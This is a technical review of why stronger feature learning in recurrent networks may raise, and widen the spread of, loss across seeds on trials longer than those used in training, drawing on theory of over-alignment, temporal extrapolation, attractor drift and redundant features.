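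The training average differs from the true signal because the noise does not cancel completely in a finite sample. A network that aligns almost perfectly with the training average is therefore misaligned with the true signal. Yeom and colleagues call this over-alignment.

#### Splitting the error

Their analysis places the trained classifier somewhere within a cone around the training average. The cone is narrow under strong feature learning and wide under weaker feature learning. They then split the classifier's error, beyond the lowest error that any classifier could achieve, into two parts:

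- Over-alignment is the lowest error of any classifier in the cone, minus the lowest error possible.
- Over-fitting is the error of the trained classifier, minus the lowest error of any classifier in the cone.

For example, suppose the signal has length 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the training average is 30° away from the true signal. A classifier that points in the true direction has an error rate of 2.3%. Under extremely strong feature learning, the cone shrinks to the training average and the error rate is 4.2%, with the extra 1.9 percentage points due entirely to over-alignment.

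If weaker feature learning instead gives a cone that extends 40° from the training average, the cone includes the true direction, so over-alignment is zero and any extra error is over-fitting. But the cone also includes directions 70° away from the true one, where the error rate is 24.7%. The best strength of feature learning balances over-alignment against over-fitting.

#### What this means for the overfitting hypothesis

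In this theory, weak feature learning causes what Yeom and colleagues call over-fitting, while excessive feature learning causes over-alignment, which means following the accidental average of a particular sample. Over-alignment is also overfitting to the training examples in the usual sense. Part of the apparent conflict with Huang and colleagues, who suggested that strong feature learning increases overfitting, is therefore a difference in terminology.

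It differs from overfitting to the training distribution, however, because enough data removes it. From their result for large samples we can derive an approximate formula for the angle φ between the training average and the true signal:

tan φ ≈ (σ/κ) · √(d/n),

where σ is the noise level, κ is the signal strength, d is the number of inputs and n is the number of training examples in the class. With σ = 1, κ = 1.5 and d = 128, the angle is about 56° for 25 examples and less than 3° for 25,000. With unlimited data the training average becomes correct, and the strongest feature learning is best.

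Like memorisation, over-alignment could therefore have affected Huang and colleagues' networks only if the networks trained repeatedly on a small fixed set of trials. In that case, it should also have raised the loss on new trials of the usual length.

The theory also covers a much simpler case than the γ experiment. It deals with classification without recurrence, assumes that training examples of the same class always point in broadly similar directions, and leaves out adaptive optimisers such as Adam. But like Huang and colleagues, Yeom and colleagues compared networks at the same training loss, so their result does not depend on strongly feature-learning networks fitting the training data better.

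### Theory that predicts good extrapolation

The mechanisms so far concern networks that process one input at a time. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, which creates new ways to fail on longer sequences but also makes some failures less likely.

#### A perfect fit can still fail

Cohen-Karlik, Ben David and colleagues (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Temporal Extrapolation*, studied a recurrent network without a squashing function:

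s(t+1) = A·s(t) + B·x(t+1), with output y(t) = C·s(t).

The correct output is the latest input multiplied by a constant, so the network should ignore all earlier inputs. An input from j steps ago affects the output in proportion to C·Aʲ·B, which should be zero for every j above 0. Training on sequences of k steps constrains this product only up to j = k − 1, however many sequences we use.

A network whose units form a ring can fail on sequences longer than those it was trained on. Each input enters at one unit, where the readout picks it up, and then moves to the next unit at every step. With 30 units and training sequences of 5 steps, the network has zero loss on every possible training sequence. But after 30 steps the input returns to the first unit and appears in the output again. The network has not memorised any examples, and more data of the same length would not reveal the fault.

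Cohen-Karlik and colleagues proved that a linear network that fits its training sequences perfectly will produce correct outputs at every length if those sequences have more steps than the network has units. This guarantee would not cover the networks of Huang and colleagues even if they were linear, because they had 128 units and trained on delays of at most 20 steps in delayed discrimination.

#### Why gradient descent may avoid the failure

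Cohen-Karlik and colleagues then asked which of the many perfect solutions gradient descent finds. They assumed that the table of recurrent weights A starts out symmetric and that the input weights B equal the readout weights C. Gradient descent preserves both properties. We can then describe the network by separate patterns of activity, or modes, where mode i shrinks or grows by a factor λᵢ at each step. The effect of an input from j steps ago becomes

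Σ uᵢ² · λᵢʲ,

where uᵢ is the strength of mode i's connection to the input and output. For j = 2, every term is a square and cannot be negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. Each mode must then either have no connection or forget immediately, which makes the output correct at all later steps too. The ring escapes this argument because its weights are not symmetric.

Linear networks and two gated types with 30 units were trained on sequences of 5 steps, using Adam and ordinary random starting weights. They continued to work on sequences of up to 15 steps. When deliberately wrong answers were added at later steps, the same networks fitted those instead. So the networks were capable of failing on long sequences, but gradient descent did not produce that failure by default.

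The proof requires a loss of exactly zero. Suppose one mode doubles at every step but has a weak connection, with u² = 0.001. Over a training sequence of three steps, the squared errors add up to 0.000021. After ten steps, however, the effect of an input is 2¹⁰ × 0.001, or about 1. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues showed that such weights exist but did not show that gradient descent finds them. Still, a network whose training stops at a loss threshold, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments, could retain a fault like this.

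#### How long the training sequences must be

*Learning Low Dimensional State Spaces with Overparameterized Recurrent Neural Nets* (Cohen-Karlik, Menuhin-Gruman et al., 2022) extended the theory from networks that must ignore the past to tasks that need memory. A small linear network, the teacher, generates the correct outputs, and a larger network learns from them. If the teacher's memory consists of m numbers, the training sequences must have more than 2m steps. Under similar assumptions about symmetry, a network that fits these sequences perfectly then gives correct outputs at every length, however large the network is.

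The case m = 1 shows why. Suppose the teacher multiplies its stored value by 0.9 at every step, and the learning network stores the value in several modes, each with its own factor. If the training loss depends only on the value after one step, half of the memory could have a factor of 0.8 and the other half a factor of 1, since these average 0.9. After ten steps, the network would retain 55% of the value, while the teacher would retain 35%. If the loss also depends on the value after two steps, the squares of the factors must average 0.81. This is the square of their average, which is possible only if every factor is 0.9.

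Experiments showed the predicted threshold. With a teacher memory of 5 numbers, errors on long sequences became small once the training sequences exceeded about 10 steps, twice the memory size. Gated networks, which are nonlinear, needed training sequences about four times the memory size. With a memory of 10 numbers, a gated network trained on 30-step sequences failed on longer ones, while one trained on 60-step sequences succeeded.

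Cohen-Karlik and colleagues also proved that a small enough loss ensures approximately correct outputs over a limited number of steps, but the required loss shrinks very quickly as the number of steps grows. For m = 1 and an error of at most 0.1, each additional step lowers the required loss by a factor of about 10,000, ignoring constants. Real networks may be accurate at much higher losses than the proof requires, but a training threshold that is adequate for 20 steps still guarantees little about 40.

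The main result of this theory requires the input and readout weights to be nearly equal. When all the weights start near zero, early training provably tends to make them so. Small starting weights are usually associated with stronger feature learning, so under this theory stronger feature learning should improve performance on longer sequences.

#### Sharing weights across time

Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, reached a similar conclusion from a different theory. They compared recurrent networks with deep networks that have separate weights for each step, both under the same μP scaling as Huang and colleagues. One task was to produce a sine wave, with the correct output available at only some time steps.

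After training on a few steps of a sine wave, the recurrent networks filled in the missing steps, while the deep networks produced outputs near zero there. A sine wave results from rotating a point by the same angle at every step. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so once it has learned the rotation from some steps, it applies that rotation at the others. According to the theory, feature learning makes this possible by linking the network's activity at different times.

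The missing steps in this experiment lay within the training sequence, where a small error in the rotation can do little harm because correct outputs at later steps constrain it. After the last training step, nothing constrains the error, so it can keep growing. The analysis also uses linear networks, a single input pattern, and noisy training with weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights toward zero. It shows that feature learning can help a recurrent network generalise over time, but it doesn't cover trials of twice the length.

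#### A single persistent memory

Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, considered a task closer to delayed discrimination. A linear network receives a pulse and has to reproduce its strength after a fixed delay τ. The network could do this in many ways, such as holding the value in one persistent mode or passing it along a chain of units that delivers it to the readout after the delay τ. The chain would fail on a longer delay because the value would already have passed the readout.

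Qian and Pehlevan showed that gradient descent from small starting weights leads to the single mode. The input, readout and recurrent weights all align with one direction, and for a pulse of strength 1 the output after a time t is

b² · e^((w − 1)·t),

where b is the size of both the input and readout weights and w is the strength of the recurrent feedback. Time is in units of the network's time constant, which sets how quickly activity fades without feedback. If w = 1, the memory lasts indefinitely. If w is smaller it fades, and if w is larger it grows.

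Their result that training ends with w = 1 for longer delays depends on an added rule that prevents w from exceeding 1. Without it, the weights still align, but w ends up larger than 1 for any delay above two time constants. The output is then correct at the trained delay but keeps growing afterwards.

We can extend their equations to see what γ would do. In this model, gradient descent keeps w − (τ/2)·b² constant. Suppose that b = 1 and w = 0 at the start, that we divide the output by γ, and that we train at a single delay of 5. The final weights then give the following outputs for a pulse of strength 1:

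| γ | Final w | Output at delay 5 | Output at delay 10 | Squared error at delay 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 1 | 1.40 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 1.33 | 1 | 5.22 | 17.8 |

All five networks have zero training loss. At low γ, the recurrent weights hardly change and the memory fades, so the output falls toward zero and the squared error cannot exceed 1. At high γ, training strengthens the feedback too much, the memory grows, and the error has no upper limit. So strong feature learning can produce a much higher loss on longer trials even if the network memorises no examples.

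The failure depends on training at a single delay, since only w = 1 gives the same output at two different delays. Huang and colleagues used a range of delays in delayed discrimination, which should prevent errors this large. Their networks also had a squashing function, which limits how far activity can grow. But a small excess of feedback could remain after training, particularly with a loss threshold, and would have a similar effect. We could look for it by checking whether outputs on longer trials are too large at high γ and too small at low γ.

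### Assumptions that could reconcile theory and experiment

The theories of recurrent networks and the γ experiment need not contradict each other, because they differ in several ways that affect longer trials.

One difference is in the starting weights. Qian and Pehlevan's result assumes that all the weights start near zero, as does Cohen-Karlik and colleagues' argument that the input and readout weights are nearly equal. Huang and colleagues made only the initial output small and, under μP, started with large random recurrent weights. Training at high γ therefore adds a strong learned part to a random part, and the random part could disturb a stored value over many steps.

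Shrinking the starting weights is equivalent to shrinking the output in the network without recurrence that Yeom and colleagues analysed, but not in a recurrent network. Halving the recurrent weights of a simple linear network makes a signal about 1,000 times weaker after 10 steps and about 1,000,000 times weaker after 20, and no single value of γ can reproduce both changes. We could test whether this difference matters by keeping γ high and reducing the starting recurrent weights. If the theory carries over to recurrent networks, the loss on longer trials should fall.

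However, large random weights are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Bauer and colleagues' networks had random weights on a comparable scale and still filled in missing steps. Bauer and colleagues also used weight decay, which removes random structure that the task does not need. Huang and colleagues studied weight penalties separately from γ, so testing a penalty at high γ would be a useful comparison.

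The size of the memory is probably not the problem, at least by the linear rule. Path integration requires remembering two numbers for the position, so training sequences of more than four steps would be enough, or more than about eight by the rule for gated networks. But the linear rule may not apply to tasks that need a nonlinear solution, such as delayed discrimination, which usually relies on several isolated fixed points that a linear network cannot have.

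Noise during training may also matter. Qian and Pehlevan trained nonlinear networks on a task modelled on recordings from mouse motor cortex, then delayed or withheld the signal to respond. Only networks trained with noise in their activity kept a stable memory through the longer delay. Noise pushes the activity away from its usual path, so training has to produce dynamics that bring it back. Without noise, a network can fit short trials even if small deviations grow, and strong feature learning gives it more freedom to change its dynamics.

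## Why it can widen the spread between seeds

Outside recurrent networks, most experiments and theory suggest that stronger feature learning makes networks from different seeds more alike. Huang and colleagues found that it also made recurrent networks' internal dynamics more alike on the training task, but made their losses on longer trials vary more. Part of this increase may come from an error that all the networks share, since a shared error also increases the spread of squared losses. But if the networks' outputs do disagree more, something must keep them similar on the training distribution while allowing them to differ outside it.

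### Evidence that feature learning makes networks more alike

A wide network adds up the contributions of many units that start out random, so much of the randomness cancels. To measure how much remains after training, Geiger and colleagues trained groups of 20 fully connected networks to sort pictures of clothing into two classes, then calculated the variance of each group's outputs across seeds. They varied the networks' width and output scale between groups.

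This variance fell in proportion to 1/width in both the lazy and rich regimes, so making the networks four times as wide halved the standard deviation. When Geiger and colleagues averaged the outputs of a whole group, the test error hardly depended on width. The extra error of narrow networks therefore came almost entirely from disagreement between seeds. Under extremely strong feature learning, equivalent to a γ above about 10,000, the variance and the test error both rose sharply. Geiger and colleagues left that regime for later work.

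Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, also varied the number of examples from which their networks learned a polynomial function. For each setting, they drew 20 training sets and 20 sets of starting weights and trained a network on each of the 400 combinations. This let them separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the training set, and most of the variance came from the starting weights. For any given amount of data, disagreement between seeds caused a smaller share of the error when feature learning was stronger.

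The share of error caused by disagreement between seeds grew with the amount of data. In this task, the error of an infinitely wide lazy network falls as 1/P² with P training examples, while the variance between seeds is about 1/N for networks with N units per layer. More data reduces the error that all seeds share but leaves the disagreement between them. Ignoring constants, the two are equal when P = √N, so a network 100 times as wide can use only 10 times as much data before disagreement causes half of its error. Stronger feature learning raised the amount of data at which this happened.

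Atanasov and colleagues explain the benefit through the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one input changes the output for another. A lazy network's kernel keeps the random irregularities it started with. Feature learning adds a large component aligned with the correct answers. Those answers are the same for every seed, so the random part has less influence.

In *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023) developed a theory of these differences for networks with the same kind of output scaling that Huang and colleagues used. In their simplest test, they trained 1,000 two-layer networks on a single example. The variance of the outputs on that example rose early in training, then fell to zero as every network fitted it. On a second input, which overlapped with the first by half, some variance remained at the end of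 training, but less at larger γ. They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, and the outputs again varied less at larger γ.

In the simplest test, the training distribution consisted of one example, so the second input lay outside it. Being outside the training distribution is therefore not enough to reverse the effect of γ.

Depth complicates this result, because in a four-layer linear network the variance between seeds peaked higher during training when feature learning was stronger, and the kernel's variance built up from layer to layer. Bordelon and Pehlevan did not test recurrent networks, but a recurrent network that runs for 20 steps resembles a 20-layer network with shared weights, so its seeds might also differ a lot partway through training. Some of that difference could remain if training stops at a loss threshold.

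Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) later extended these comparisons to larger models in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They found that wide enough feature-learning networks gave nearly the same outputs on individual test inputs if they trained on fresh data. This took a width of about 128 channels for an easy image task, 512 for ImageNet and 4,000 for a language task. On the harder tasks, networks of different widths became less alike as training went on, and repeating the training data increased the differences. They also found that an average of many narrow networks did worse than one wide network, so disagreement between seeds explains only part of why small networks perform worse.

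When Huang and colleagues held γ at 1 and made the recurrent networks wider, losses on longer trials also varied less across seeds in all four tasks, as expected. Random differences that average out over many units therefore seem to contribute to the spread. The theory does not explain why a larger γ should increase the spread.

### Features that the training data do not constrain

If a weight never affects the loss, training leaves it at its random starting value, as with q in the earlier example of underspecification. We can see how γ changes the effect of such a weight by adding a second input to the two-weight model. The output is now a·(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), minus its starting value and divided by γ, and the correct answer is x₁. Both a and w₁ start at 1. The weight w₂ starts at a random value with a standard deviation of 1 across seeds, and x₂ is 0 throughout training.

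Training brings a and w₁ to √(1 + γ) and never changes w₂. On a test input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the correct answer is 0, but the output is

w₂ · (√(1 + γ) − 1)/γ.

Its standard deviation across seeds falls from 0.50 at γ = 0.01 to 0.25 at γ = 8. Missing data can therefore make seeds differ at any γ, but in this model the difference shrinks as feature learning gets stronger, as it did in Bordelon and Pehlevan's two-layer networks.

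The result can reverse if feature learning also makes the features steeper. Suppose networks are trained to output −1 for an input of −1 and +1 for an input of +1, with no training data in between. If every network joins these two points with a straight line, they all output 0.3 for an input of 0.3. If each network instead jumps from −1 to +1 at a point set by its seed, drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, then 80% of the networks output +1 for that input and 20% output −1. The standard deviation of their outputs is 0.8, although they all fit the training data perfectly.

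Petrini and colleagues, who studied image classifiers, argued that feature learning can make networks rely on sharp features. A recurrent memory can also contain sharp boundaries, with stored values on either side drifting toward different fixed points. Whether a larger γ sharpens or moves these boundaries is an open question.

### Redundant features

Several features often predict the correct answer equally well in training, and a network needs only one of them. In *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, Zhang and Bottou (2023) define two sets of features as equivalent if a linear readout does no better with both sets together than with either alone. They proved that if two training runs, such as two that differ only in their seed, both reach the lowest possible expected loss, their features are equivalent on the training distribution. The features need not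 be equivalent on a different distribution.

To test this, they trained ResNet-50 image classifiers on ImageNet with different seeds and joined the features of several networks into one list. They then trained a new linear readout on the list, either for ImageNet or for iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals.

| Features | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
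| One network | 75.58% | 37.91% |
| One network, four times as wide | 78.46% | 38.71% |
| Four networks joined | 78.15% | 46.55% |
| Ten networks joined | 78.36% | 49.65% |

On ImageNet, joining ten networks trained from different seeds helped no more than using one wider network. On iNaturalist, joining them raised accuracy by almost 12 percentage points, while the wider network gained less than 1. The ten networks had evidently learned different features, many of which mattered much more on iNaturalist than on ImageNet.

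Zhang and Bottou suggest that a single run loses such features because nothing in training preserves a feature that doesn't improve the training loss. Weight decay can also remove redundant features. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a small amount raised accuracy on that task from 91.4% to 94.9%. But when a new readout used the network's features for CIFAR-100, weight decay lowered accuracy from 49.7% to 29.2%. Huang and colleagues trained without weight decay, so this cause does not apply to their γ experiment.

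These tests used new classes and new readouts, which longer trials do not, but a similar choice can arise in a memory network. For example, the network could store the first pulse in a memory that lasts indefinitely or in one that vanishes after 25 steps. Both work equally well for delays of up to 20 steps, but only the lasting memory remains after 40 steps.

Zhang and Bottou did not vary the strength of feature learning, but a small model shows how γ could affect this choice. Let x₁ be the signal from the lasting memory and x₂ the signal from the other. Each signal passes through three weights in a row to the output, and the three start at the same value. We again subtract the starting output and divide by γ. In half of the seeds, the weights for the lasting memory start at 1.1 and those for the other memory at 0.9, and in the other half these values are swapped. During training, both signals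 are 1 and the correct output is 1. On a long delay, x₂ is 0, but the correct output is still 1.

| γ | Output on a long delay if the lasting memory starts ahead | Output on a long delay if it starts behind | Mean loss | Standard deviation of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

All of these networks have zero training loss, but the mean and standard deviation of their losses on long delays both rise with γ. The pathway that starts ahead grows faster, and a larger γ makes the weights grow further, so the lead widens more. If each pathway had only two weights, both pathways would grow by the same factor, and their shares of the output would stay at 60% and 40% for every γ.

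Redundant features can therefore produce the pattern Huang and colleagues found, at least in a network with enough successive weights. A recurrent network applies its weights many times, so it may behave more like the longer pathway. The size of the effect depends on the starting weights and on how many redundant memories the task allows, and neither is known for their networks.

### Small differences that grow with time

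Networks that use the same features can also diverge, because a recurrent network's errors build up from step to step. If three networks each store a value of 1 and multiply it at every step, the first by 0.999, the second by 1.000 and the third by 1.001, their stored values move further apart with each step.

| | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value, first network | 0.905 | 0.819 |
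| Stored value, second network | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored value, third network | 1.105 | 1.221 |
| Mean squared error | 0.007 | 0.027 |
| Standard deviation of squared error | 0.005 | 0.020 |

Doubling the trial length makes both the mean and the standard deviation about four times as large for the same networks, so a large spread on longer trials is not evidence of feature learning or overfitting. But Huang and colleagues compared groups on trials of the same length, so longer trials alone cannot explain the larger spread at high γ. Feature learning can explain it only if γ changes how the multipliers are distributed across seeds.

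The stopping rule limits how the multipliers can change. If they moved further from 1 and nothing else changed, the training loss would rise, and training would continue until the loss fell. But γ could change how much of the training loss comes from the multipliers and how much comes from errors that do not grow with time.

Suppose every network is trained until its loss after 100 steps is 0.012. The three networks at low γ have multipliers of 0.9995, 1 and 1.0005, and the three at high γ have multipliers of 0.999, 1 and 1.001. A constant error accounts for the part of each network's loss that its multiplier doesn't. After 200 steps, the loss has a mean of 0.017 and a standard deviation of 0.004 at low γ, and a mean of 0.033 and a standard deviation of 0.016 at high γ.

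#### Drift in trained memory networks

Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, studied this kind of drift in networks that remember an angle. A network that remembered angles perfectly would have a ring of resting states, one for each angle, and could stay in any of them indefinitely. This ring is a continuous attractor. Almost any change to the weights, however small, destroys it, so we should not expect training to produce one exactly.

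A small change does not destroy the memory at once, though. Ságodi and colleagues applied a theorem which shows that a ring remains, provided the original ring attracts nearby activity strongly enough. After a disturbance, activity still returns quickly to the ring, but it then moves slowly along it. If x₀ is the starting state, x(t, x₀) is the state after a time t, and v is the highest speed anywhere on the ring, then

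average over x₀ of |x(t, x₀) − x₀| ≤ v·t.

For example, if a stored angle never moves by more than 0.02° per step, the average error is at most 5.1° after 256 steps and 10.2° after 512. Doubling the number of steps doubles this limit, so the squared error can grow about fourfold, as in the three-network example. The formula is not useful over very long times, because an angle cannot be wrong by more than 180°.

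The long-term error depends instead on where the activity comes to rest. In most of the trained networks, the ring contained a limited number of stable fixed points, with an unstable one between each neighbouring pair. A stored angle drifts to one of the stable points and stays there. A less common type of network had no fixed points on the ring, so its activity kept circling and it eventually lost the angle.

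To compare such networks, Ságodi and colleagues trained two types of gated network and basic recurrent networks with three activation functions. They used three sizes, from 64 to 256 units, and trained ten networks for each combination. In the task they analysed most closely, networks used rotation speed to track a direction over 256 steps. The researchers excluded networks with a normalised error above 1%. Some of the remaining networks had similar errors at 256 steps but very different errors later, because they had different numbers of fixed points. Turner and colleagues had also found networks that produced the same trained output through different solutions.

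The average long-term error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points. This is because, if n stable points are equally spaced around a circle and each angle drifts to the nearest one, the angles drift by 90°/n on average. A network with 4 stable points ends up with an average error of 22.5°, and one with 12 ends up with 7.5°, even if both drift at the same speed at first.

By the same formula, networks with 4 and 5 stable points have long-term errors of 22.5° and 18°, a gap of 4.5°, while networks with 12 and 13 have errors of 7.5° and 6.9°, a gap of 0.6°. If stronger feature learning left the networks with fewer stable points, their average error and the spread of their errors would both increase, even if the number of points varied no more between seeds than before.

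Delayed discrimination can fail in a similar way, although pulse strengths lie along a line instead of a circle. Suppose a network has stable points for strengths of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. If the first pulse has a strength of 4.8, the stored value slowly drifts toward 4. A second pulse of 4.5 is weaker than the first, but the network classifies it as stronger once the stored value has fallen below 4.5. A network trained from another seed, with stable points elsewhere, would fail on other pairs of pulses.

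Drift may also help explain the effect of width. In one hand-built model that Ságodi and colleagues examined, the ring has as many stable points as the network has units. If trained networks also gain stable points as they get wider, their memories should drift less far, which would fit Huang and colleagues' finding that wider networks have a smaller spread.

Ságodi and colleagues did not vary the strength of feature learning, so their results do not show that γ changes the number of fixed points or the speed of drift. Their comparison also mixed networks of different types and sizes, so some of the variation must come from those differences rather than from the seed. They added noise to the hidden state during training, and networks trained without that noise may drift away from the ring as well as along it.

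### What similar dynamics on training trials leave open

Huang and colleagues found that stronger feature learning made networks' dynamics more alike but their behaviour on longer trials less alike. The other three factors they varied (more complex tasks, wider networks and penalties on the weights) made both more alike. They describe the link between dynamics and behaviour as an open question.

Huang and colleagues compared dynamics only on training trials, so drift over time is the explanation their measurements most clearly leave open. Their distance measure, Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), might not be able to detect the small differences that cause drift. If three networks differed only in having multipliers of 0.999, 1.000 and 1.001, the largest distance between them would be about 0.002. To estimate the noise in the measure, Huang and colleagues split the activity of single networks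 in half and compared the halves. For the simplest version of delayed discrimination, these distances had a 95% interval of 0.039 to 0.064. A difference of 0.002 would be far below this noise, although the comparison is rough because the check used networks from the task-complexity experiment and the scale of DSA depends on its settings.

The average distance could therefore fall at high γ because the large differences between networks disappeared, while the small differences that control drift stayed the same or grew.

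Huang and colleagues also discarded the components of activity that made up the last 1% of the variance. If one of these has 0.5% of the variance at step 20 and its amplitude then grows by 10% per step, its variance will be about 45 times as large by step 40. Qian and Pehlevan showed that small components can matter even without such growth. In networks optimised to remember a pulse with as little activity as possible, the components with the most variance were not the ones with the most influence on the output. Ordinary training on their task aligned the high-variance components with the influential ones, so this is less of a concern there.

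The fall in DSA distance counts more strongly against some forms of redundancy. If one network stored the first pulse in a lasting memory and another stored it in a memory that was already fading by step 20, their dynamics on training trials would differ, and DSA should detect the difference. However, DSA compares hidden activity and ignores the readout. Two networks could contain the same pair of memories but combine them in different proportions, as in the model with three weights in a row, and DSA would miss this if only the readout weights differed. We therefore can't rule out redundant features on this evidence.

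Features that the training data do not constrain could also still explain the spread, because DSA on training trials does not measure activity that occurs only on longer trials. But the small model of this effect predicts less spread at high γ, so this explanation is weaker by itself than drift or redundancy.

Seeds can also converge on a solution that works poorly on longer trials. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that trains networks one after another and penalises each for activity that a linear model can predict from the earlier networks. These networks solved standard neuroscience tasks without fixed points or slowly changing memories, and they sometimes did better than ordinary networks in difficult out-of-distribution tests. If strong feature learning draws every seed toward a memory that relies on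 nearly exact multipliers, the networks will look alike on training trials, but the small remaining errors in those multipliers will determine how each one behaves on longer trials.

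## Separating overfitting from task difficulty

The rival explanation is that longer trials are hard for any small recurrent network, so losses would be high and scattered however we trained it.

"Hard" cannot mean that the error is unavoidable. In delayed discrimination the two pulses determine the correct answer, so a perfect program would have zero loss at any delay. It has to mean that networks of this design do badly even when we train them on the longer trials. We can therefore split a network's OOD loss into two parts:

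OOD loss = attainable loss + excess loss.

The attainable loss is the loss that networks of the same design reach on the longer trials after training on trials of that length. If difficulty alone explained the out-of-distribution loss, the attainable loss would account for nearly all of it. Overfitting to the training distribution would appear as out-of-distribution loss above the attainable loss.

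### What the γ sweep rules out

Huang and colleagues varied γ but kept the task, the test and the number of units the same. The set of functions that the network can compute also stayed the same, because multiplying the readout weights by γ cancels the division by γ. In principle, the lowest attainable loss is therefore the same for all values of γ. Subtracting it from every loss changes neither the gap between two groups' means nor the standard deviation within a group. If only task difficulty mattered, the mean and spread of the loss would stay flat as γ increased, but both rose in three of the four tasks.

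Difficulty could still interact with training. Suppose a stored value drifts by 0.005 per step after weak feature learning and by 0.01 per step after strong feature learning. After 20 steps the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.04, a gap of 0.03. After 40 steps they are 0.04 and 0.16, a gap of 0.12. Doubling the delay therefore makes the effect of training four times as large. Because the squared error is the square of the drift per step times the number of steps, the gap of 0.12 can't be divided into one part due to the delay and another due to training.

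Strong feature learning could also make training harder at every trial length. At high γ, the units' limited activity forces the readout weights to grow, and gradient descent may work badly as a result. Networks trained at high γ on delays of up to 40 steps would then do poorly too. Loss on the longer trials would rise with γ without any network overfitting to short ones.

### How the wording changed

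The first version of the paper, from October 2024, covered task complexity but had no γ sweep. In the May 2025 version, Huang and colleagues wrote that the rise in OOD loss and spread may partly reflect overfitting "rather than inherent task difficulty". In the later NeurIPS proceedings version, they wrote that the rise "may partially reflect overfitting to the training distribution" and dropped the phrase about task difficulty.

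The May wording presents overfitting and difficulty as alternatives. The γ sweep supports that contrast if difficulty is an obstacle that is the same for every network, but not if difficulty magnifies faults that come from training. The later wording contains no claim about difficulty. To settle the question, we would need the loss of networks trained on the longer trials, which neither version reports.

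### The contravariance principle

Difficulty has a second meaning in this literature that leads to the opposite prediction. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) argued that harder training tasks should make networks more alike. Many different networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort real photographs into 1,000 classes. Any two that succeed at the harder task are therefore more likely to work in the same way. Cao and Yamins call this the contravariance principle because the number of solutions falls as difficulty rises.

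In the sense used here, task A is harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. Delays of 5 to 40 steps are therefore harder than delays of 5 to 20, and adding a second objective to a task also makes it harder. Cao and Yamins call the principle that a harder task has no more solutions than an easier one a tautology, since adding a requirement can only remove solutions. The principle holds "all else equal", including network size.

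However, the tautology is about the set of solutions, and OOD loss can have a larger standard deviation over a smaller set. Suppose ten networks solve the easier task, with OOD losses of 0.02 for one, 0.06 for eight and 0.10 for the last. The standard deviation is 0.018. If only the two extreme networks also solve the harder task, the standard deviation rises to 0.04, although the range is the same. Training also doesn't pick solutions evenly from the set. So the principle makes a smaller spread plausible on harder tasks, but does not guarantee it.

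The effect of network size shows the same gap between the solutions that exist and the ones training finds. Larger networks have more solutions, so by the principle they should differ more. In the first version of their paper, Huang and colleagues found that larger networks had less similar dynamics. In the later version, which used μP to keep feature learning comparable across sizes, larger networks were more alike.

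Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turned the principle into theorems in *Contravariance Theory*. They measure a task's difficulty by m, the smallest number of units in a layer whose nonlinearity a network must use to reach a given loss. A unit counts as used if its response is nonlinear somewhere within the range of the task's inputs and the next layer depends on it. They proved that if the activity of two networks matches up to a linear map and a shift, both in that layer and in the next, then at least a fraction m/d of the first network's units must match individual units in the second, where d is the number of units in the layer. If a task needs 12 units, the guaranteed minimum is 75% in a layer of 16 but about 9% in a layer of 128.

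They also proved that agreement at the last layer spreads back through the earlier layers, for almost all networks without redundant units. These theorems cover feedforward networks and transformers, and define agreement on the task's own inputs. Two networks could agree in this sense for every delay of up to 20 steps and still behave differently at 40. The theory is therefore more relevant to how similar the networks' dynamics are during training trials than to their OOD loss.

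### What happened as tasks became more complex

Huang and colleagues made the training task more complex in several ways.

| Change | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More channels or dimensions | All four | Remember three signals instead of two, or track a position in three dimensions instead of two |
| More frequencies | Sine wave generation | Produce a larger set of different waves |
| Longer memory | Delayed discrimination | Wait longer between the pulses |
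| Added objective | Delayed discrimination | Report the size of the difference between the pulses as well as its sign |

As task complexity increased, OOD losses and dynamics varied less between networks, while recurrent weights varied more. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment that added channels to sine wave generation, this time using gated recurrent units. They again found more similar dynamics and less similar weights, but do not report OOD losses for those networks.

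The added objective is an example of how a constraint can narrow the range of solutions. A network that only has to output which pulse was stronger can settle at one of two points, one for each answer. If it must also output the difference in strength, its activity has to vary along a line, with a position for every possible difference, which rules out solutions that only separate the two answers.

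Huang and colleagues report different effects of longer memory in two versions of their paper. In the first, they measured complexity by the entropy of the inputs and outputs, which is the average amount of information they carry. A flip-flop channel whose output is +1 and −1 equally often carries one bit, and three such channels carry three. Lengthening the delay hardly affects this measure, and they wrote that it left the variability between networks unchanged. In the later version, they include longer memory among the changes that reduce variability. The result for channels is consistent across both versions, so it is safer to rely on.

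#### Averaging over channels

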